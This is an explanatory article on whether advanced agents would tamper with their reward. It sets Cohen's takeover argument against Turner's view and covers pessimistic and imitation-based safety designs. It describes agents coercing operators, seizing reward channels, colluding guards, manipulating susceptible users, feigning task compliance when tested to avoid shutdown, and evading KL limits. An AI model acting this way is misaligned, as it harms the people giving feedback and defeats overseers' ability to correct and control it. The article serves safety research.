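People might use other advanced agents as guards. Cohen replies that guards that maximise reward would also intervene in their own reward if they could. A more capable agent could offer to run a program that secures maximal reward for all of them forever, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. If two agents were equally capable, he expects them to cooperate and leave people out, because the same defences against comets would protect both agents.

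With two agents, a designer could reward one for thwarting the other. Cohen thinks this would be unstable, since a single mistake by either agent could decide the contest. For instance, if both acted by sending text to people, one might lose people's trust and therefore nearly all its influence.

Cohen's reply assumes that the guards satisfy assumptions 1 to 4. A guard with a very short horizon would gain nothing from reward that lasts forever. The guards also need good reason to believe the offer, since the stronger agent could instead protect its own reward with the energy needed to protect theirs. Cohen thinks they would accept, but does not explain how they could check that the stronger agent would keep its promise.

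### A person at the keyboard

Cohen's central example of reinforcement learning has no magic box. A person at a computer reports how happy she is with the world, and the agent tries to improve it by her standard. Several hypotheses can then explain the agent's reward. For the robot and its operator, they might be:

| What reward depends on | How the robot could raise it |
|---|---|
| How good the work is | Do better work |
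| How good she believes the work is | Show her a staged picture |
| Which number she enters | Threaten or persuade her |
| Which number reaches the computer | Replace her or take over the keyboard |

Cohen says that if the robot believed only the operator's real satisfaction counted, taking over the world might be a poor plan, because she would object. He also thinks that maximising someone's satisfaction, while not quite what people want, would at least require a fairly good world. Hibbard's brain surgery example is a reason to doubt this, because the altered person really is satisfied.

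The robot may not need to run an experiment to learn that the keyboard matters. Suppose the operator means to enter 0.1 but enters 1 by mistake. The robot then receives a reward that matches the key she pressed rather than her opinion. A program that attributes reward to her opinion could treat this exception as chance, but if the robot saw her slip, a program that includes the keyboard would predict the reward better. Ordinary accidents can therefore replace assumptions 2 and 4 in explaining how the robot discovers the hypothesis, though it still needs a reason to act on it.

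### Goals learned from human actions

Cohen and colleagues have concerns about several proposed remedies, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from human behaviour. In the interview, Cohen says that the agent receives a record of human actions through some machine. It could infer that people chose those actions because they do some good, or because the machine records them, which also reliably happens. An agent that believed the second explanation would take over the machine to ensure that it kept recording humanlike actions.

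Cohen adds that an agent might more plausibly dismiss the second explanation from the start. A person makes dinner whether or not anyone records it, and an agent that knows this has evidence that she isn't cooking for the sake of the record. The designer can also exclude the explanation. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, she chooses which reward functions the robot considers, and if none of them refers to the records, no amount of data can lead the robot to a goal that does. The robot's safety then depends on whether she chose the right reward functions.

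The same point limits the argument about reward. When the agent reads a 1 from the paper, the box hypothesis fails only because reward is defined as whatever the agent receives. Everitt and Hutter's agent treats reward as evidence about a person's wishes, so it could regard the 1 as a false report, but only if its designer gave it beliefs that allow for false reports. AIXI has no such beliefs about its goal, because its formula adds up the numbers it receives.

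### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that agents trained with reward will probably not make reward their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

In training, reward changes a network so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely in similar situations. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to put rubbish in bins. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training has not given it a tendency to press the button. It may even avoid doing so, because the resulting reward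 would reinforce button-pressing and could weaken its concern with rubbish.

Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimisers because it selects for high reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most people do not aim to do that.

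Turner makes an exception for AIXI, which is a reward maximiser by definition. He expects it to kill its users unless its reward is something like a constant, but he considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real system whose training leads towards AIXI in the limit. According to a 2023 note, the essay addresses policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly and need no model of the world. Turner and Cohen therefore agree about AIXI but disagree about whether the conclusion extends to trained systems.

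In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano thought it implausible that incomplete exploration alone would lead an agent to learn to pursue the task instead of reward, unless the two matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden noted that an agent trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. Steven Byrnes replied that such small advantages may not decide what the agent learns to pursue, since other features of the training method could favour the task. An agent that already cared about the task might also deliberately avoid experiences that would change its aims.

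They did not settle the question. A later forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is true.

### Cohen's answer

In 2023, when asked about Turner's argument, Cohen suggested doing without the word "reward". An agent that moves from one video game to another has to observe some sign of how well it is doing, such as the score. If it treats the score as evidence about what it should do, and can interfere with what it sees, the problem arises whatever people call the score. Cohen gave the example of a chatbot that treats hearing "perfect, that's great" as the sign of success and could try to control what its microphone picks up.

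Cohen also doubts that an agent could gain far more reward than any person without trying to. Turner would say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen says it believes that reward comes from winning. Cohen thinks the two descriptions mean the same thing, but he prefers his own because it shows that such an agent needs a very strong initial bias towards one hypothesis. Such a bias would violate assumption 3, and designers could try to create it or check for it.

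He has two answers to the comparison with evolution. Evolution improves designs slowly, while training algorithms can discard a poor policy quickly. Evolution also responds only to what actually happens. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, but an algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world that contains them and train a policy for it in advance.

These answers are strongest for an agent that keeps learning its task from feedback while it works, because such an agent needs a signal that travels through the physical world. But an agent can learn from a signal without making the signal its goal. A cook who uses a thermometer to tell when the meat is done has no reason to warm the thermometer with her hand. Cohen's answer shows that an advanced agent would have a signal to tamper with, but whether it would want to depends on how it interprets that signal, which the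 video game example does not settle.

Cohen's answers are weaker for a system that receives no more reward after training and acts on what it has already learned. Such a system might have learned to pursue reward, the task, or something else that accompanied both. Cohen expects these systems to be less useful in some settings because they cannot detect that they have learned the wrong goal. This is a prediction about which systems people will build, and the argument about the box and the camera does not establish it.

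### Turner's later view

Turner later withdrew one of his arguments in an essay on his website, TurnTrout. He had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. But language models learn from text before anyone trains them with reward, so they already have the concept. They may also have picked up the idea that smart AIs always pursue reward, and may come to act it out. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

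Turner separates two kinds of behaviour that people call reward hacking. In reward optimisation, a system pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to satisfy the stated task, such as writing the expected test results into its code. He thinks almost all the reward hacking that people have observed in language models is specification gaming.

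The line between them is not always clear. A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, the LessWrong version of the essay, doubted that the distinction is natural. Another suggested drawing the causal chain that leads to reward and asking where the system intervenes. In the operator's case, the chain would run from the work to her beliefs, then to the number she enters, and finally to the computer. An agent that stages a picture intervenes near the start of this chain, while one that seizes the keyboard intervenes near the end.

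### Whether interfering would pay

Even an agent that pursues reward may decide not to interfere with it. The robot in the operator example keeps working if coercion is too likely to fail permanently. Cohen's assumption 4 concerns only how much reward an agent gives up by running a test. A robot could give up very little reward to discover that its reward depends on what is typed at the keyboard, and still judge seizing the keyboard too risky.

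Cohen agrees that interfering successfully is hard, because the agent would have to take over the world. His interviewer points out that powerful groups of people have tried this and failed. Cohen accepts this, but his argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find a workable plan if one exists. He admits that such an agent may be much more advanced than people, and thinks it plausible, though not particularly likely, that nobody will build one for another 80 years.

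He sees the argument as moving uncertainty into its assumptions. If they hold, the conclusion follows in practice as well as in theory. This helps designers, who can target one assumption at a time, but it also means that the argument cannot give a probability of disaster. Someone who doubts that any plan for taking control would be reliable enough rejects assumption 5 or 6, but can still accept the part of the argument about the box and the camera.

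### Experiments with language models

Training on people's ratings can produce manipulation even if the system has no long-term plan. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in several practical settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who gave better ratings in response. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly towards everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by another language model helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

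This is close to the problem Hutter raised about human teachers, since the models obtained reward by influencing the people who gave it. But the experiment does not show that they pursued ratings as a goal. Turner's account also predicts that training will strengthen flattery towards lonely users if it brings high ratings. The users were also simulated, so the 2% result is better evidence of what training can pick out than of how easily real people give in.

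Africa and Ting's language models inflated their own grades when those grades determined their reward, but this result leaves the same question open. Training made high grades more common because they brought high reward. This could happen without the models understanding the arrangement or planning to exploit it.

Turner cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, that tested for tampering more directly by trying to lead the language model Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. According to Turner's later essay, Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials, although the function was clearly broken. He counts this in favour of his prediction. The result is evidence that the model usually did not tamper when it had the opportunity, but it doesn't show what a system that plans for reward over a long horizon would do.

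Turner has also specified what result would prove him wrong. When a system could have either the reward or the completed task but not both, it would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by deceiving whoever assigns the reward. This behaviour would have to come from ordinary training, without instructions to maximise reward. A second prediction concerns whether the behaviour would still appear in a model that had never read about AI, or could otherwise be shown to result from training alone.

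A system that passed this test would refute Turner's prediction. Choosing the completed task would fail the test, but it would not refute Cohen's argument, because an agent that satisfied assumptions 1 to 4 could have reason to make the same choice. If it understood that it was being tested and could not yet prevent people from switching it off, choosing the completed task would be the best way to protect its future reward.

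## Agents that stay close to what a human mentor would do

In his argument about the box and the camera, Cohen assumes that the agent will run an experiment if the information is worth more than what it gives up by running the test. In his Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, he develops agents for which the assumptions behind the argument need not hold. These agents rely on a human mentor, who can choose an action in the agent's place. Some still maximise reward, while others only try to act as the mentor would.

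### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic agent. Like AIXI, it maximises reward, but instead of averaging over all its world-models, it chooses each action as follows:

1. It keeps the most probable world-models until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.
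2. It values each plan by its expected reward in whichever of these models is worst for that plan, and picks the plan with the highest value.
3. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. If this exceeds the value of its own plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

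Suppose the robot in the operator example has 1,000 steps left. It does not know whether its reward depends on the operator's satisfaction or on the number entered at her keyboard. Honest work earns a total reward of 700 either way. If the robot spends one step testing the keyboard and then does whatever works best, it earns 1,000 if the keyboard determines the reward and 699.3 if her satisfaction does. An agent that considers both equally likely expects about 850 from the test and runs it. The pessimistic agent values the test at its worst case, 699.3, which is less than 700, so it keeps working.

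Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument informally and do not claim it is conclusive. The argument fails if a typing error leads the agent to drop the hypothesis about satisfaction.

### Events without precedent

Their main safety theorem does not require that hypothesis. For any event that has never happened, such as the robot coercing its operator, the agent's class of models includes a copy of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two, so the copy's weight stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If the agent retains the copy, coercion has a worst-case value of zero.

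The following weights are invented, again with 1,000 steps left:

| World-model | Weight | Honest work | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion works nine times in ten | 99% | 700 | 891 |
| Coercion brings zero reward forever | 1% | 700 | 0 |

An agent that averages over the models values coercion at about 882 and coerces the operator. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 also coerces the operator, because the first model alone exceeds that threshold. With β = 0.995, the agent keeps both models and works honestly.

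By the theorem, the probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the prior weight of the true model and c is the copy's weight as a fraction of w. This probability approaches zero as β approaches 1. If the copy's extra rule takes 20 bits, c is about a millionth. With w = 1/2, the designer would then have to set β within about five billionths of 1 to guarantee a risk below 1%.

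The designer does not have to describe the event or even recognise it when it happens. The agent's models only need enough time and memory to compute whether it has occurred. The mentor does not have to recognise danger either, as long as he would not cause the event himself. This is an advantage over having a person watch the agent and intervene, because that person might not see where unfamiliar actions were leading.

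Cohen and Hutter also prove that, in the limit, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as that of the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. These results assume that the agent's classes of models include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They do not specify how long either change takes.

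The safety theorem does not cover events that have already happened. A mentor who never threatens the operator may still flatter her occasionally. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 1/2. The agent chooses the first action more than half the time in the long run, however high β is, so it can outperform its mentor. But if the first action is to flatter the operator and the second is to give her an honest report, the agent will flatter her more often than the mentor did.

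### Imitation without reward

An agent that only imitates the mentor has no reward to gain by manipulating the mentor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents such an agent, which learns from the mentor's actions while it is already at work in an environment that never resets. The agent keeps a set of the most probable models of the mentor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the mentor to act instead.

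Suppose one model predicts that the mentor will clean with probability 0.8 and tidy with probability 0.2. Another predicts 0.6 for cleaning, 0.3 for tidying and 0.1 for threatening the operator. The agent then cleans with probability 0.6, tidies with probability 0.2, never threatens the operator, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

As long as the true model of the mentor is in the set, the agent never chooses an action with a higher probability than he would. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight and α is a number the designer sets. A smaller α keeps more models in the set. Even if we count the actions the mentor takes when asked, the total probability of any action is at most twice what it would be if he always acted. A given 10-step sequence of threats is therefore at most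 about 1,000 times as likely as it would be from the mentor in the same situation. If he would never make the threats, the sequence has zero probability.

The expected sum of the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking for help is also provably finite, so requests become rare but may never stop. In a small simulation, the agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency and considered about half a million models of the mentor. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left the agency.

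The theoretical limits are much looser than these results. If all the models in the simulation start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>. Another theorem limits the probability that a bad event happens during the agent's whole life, based on how probable the event would be if the mentor were acting. For that limit to be informative over the length of this simulation, the mentor's probability of causing the event would have to be less than 1 divided by a number with more than 10<sup>19</sup> digits. In practice, the guarantee is mainly useful for things the mentor would never do.

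The theorems require a model in the class to match the mentor's behaviour exactly, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a real person's behaviour may not match any of the models. The designer also has to estimate w to choose α. And if the mentor manipulates people, the agent learns to do the same.

### A penalty for departing from an imitator

A common compromise is to let the agent maximise reward but penalise it for departing from an imitator. Developers have trained chatbots this way, with a language model that predicts human text as the imitator. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence, which is how much evidence the agent's actions are expected to give an observer that they came from the agent and not the imitator. If the agent is certain to take an action that the imitator would take with a probability of one in a million, the divergence is about 20 bits.

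*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that keeping an agent close to an imitator of a human mentor can fail if the imitator is a Bayesian predictor. The imitator has no data on how the mentor behaves in an entirely new situation, so it cannot rule out strange behaviour there. It gives such behaviour a small probability, which is larger if a short program can describe the behaviour. An agent that maximises reward can then choose that behaviour.

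For every program that models the mentor, another behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then maximises reward, so both fit the data equally well. If the additional instructions take 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. The agent can therefore follow the second program for a total divergence of about 20 bits, however long it continues. The pessimistic agent avoids coercing the operator because something new might bring disaster, but this agent can do it because the imitator assigns some probability to the mentor coercing the operator in a new situation.

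For example, the robot might wait for its first snowfall and then coerce the operator. With 1,000 steps left, coercion raises its expected reward by 191 and causes a one-time divergence of 20 bits. A penalty would deter it only if it subtracted more than about 9.5 units of reward per bit. Averaged over those 1,000 steps, the divergence is 0.02 bits per step.

More training data helps very little. The theorem's limit on the divergence depends on the complexity of describing an event that has not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for the simplest such event, this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

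Replacing the KL divergence with another measure may make things worse. Any finite KL limit forbids actions to which the imitator gives zero probability. A limit on total variation distance, which measures the largest difference in probability, can allow them. Under such a limit, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. The agent's reward was a score between 0 and 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for each conversation.

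The agent with the 20-nat budget learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored 0.5. The agent used much of its budget to establish this pattern at the start and very little to continue it. The agent with the 10-nat budget was only partly successful. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

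Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations. They infer that the agent had departed further from real human behaviour than from Mixtral's model of it. In longer conversations, the agent was silent at least as often even though the divergence per token was lower, so they advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

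The experiment shows that a limited budget may not prevent a lasting change in behaviour, but it did not test whether an agent would manipulate whoever gives the reward. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian predictor. Cohen and colleagues also say they did not test their claim that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. In the peer-reviewed version, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) call the theory only "plausibly relevant in practice".

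A LessWrong response under the same title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, suggests looking at summaries of an agent's behaviour. Strange behaviour with a low KL divergence might still have a strange summary, while the summary of good behaviour would look normal. It adds that someone would need to test whether a model's probabilities for the summaries reflect this difference.

### Quantilisation and a more cautious imitator

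Quantilisation, which chooses at random among high-scoring options, has a related weakness if the options come from a learned imitator. Suppose the mentor would never coerce the operator, but the imitator gives coercion a probability of one in a million. A quantiliser that picks from the best 0.1% of the imitator's plans makes coercion at most 1,000 times more likely, so its probability is at most 0.1%. But if it picks from the best millionth, it might always coerce the operator. Mild quantilisation can keep the risk low, but it limits the risk relative to the imitator's probabilities, not the mentor's.

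Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the KL limit against the imitator from the 2021 paper. With high probability, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor would. They prove that, when this holds, any agent within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the mentor. In the snowfall example, the imitator would give coercion zero probability, so the agent could not choose it.

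The cautious imitator may give every action zero probability, and then the agent has to stop and ask for help. Nobody has found a practical way to approximate this imitator for large language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that comparing several models might be a step in the right direction. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on this without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

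### What the designs cost

These designs can delay or prevent useful innovation. A better way of cleaning the kitchen is as new to the pessimistic agent as coercion is, so one of the models it retains may predict disaster from it. The agent may have to wait for the mentor to try the new method first. The cautious imitator has no reason to try anything the mentor would not do. Adding a reward and a KL limit gives the agent some room to improve on the mentor, but Cohen and colleagues accept that the limit could still restrict superhuman performance.

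Cohen and Hutter expect a pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor modestly. They suggest, with some hesitation, that people "very often" overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. This is an argument for an agent with β = 0.99, but in the operator example the theorem required a β within five billionths of 1 to keep the risk of coercion below 1%. An agent that cautious can safely exploit only patterns that are almost completely certain, so it may have far fewer chances to outperform the mentor.

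The mentor has the most work early on, when the agent knows little and its models' predictions differ most. The 2020 and 2021 papers both suggest having him choose every action at first, because this can greatly increase the weight of the true model and so strengthen the guarantees. He must remain available afterwards, since the agent may need his help in a new situation.

The pessimistic agent also takes too much computation unless its class of models is very simple. Cohen told Hear This Idea in 2023 that he was trying to make pessimistic reinforcement learning work in practice with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating unknown functions. He called the work "tricky" and said something in it was not working.
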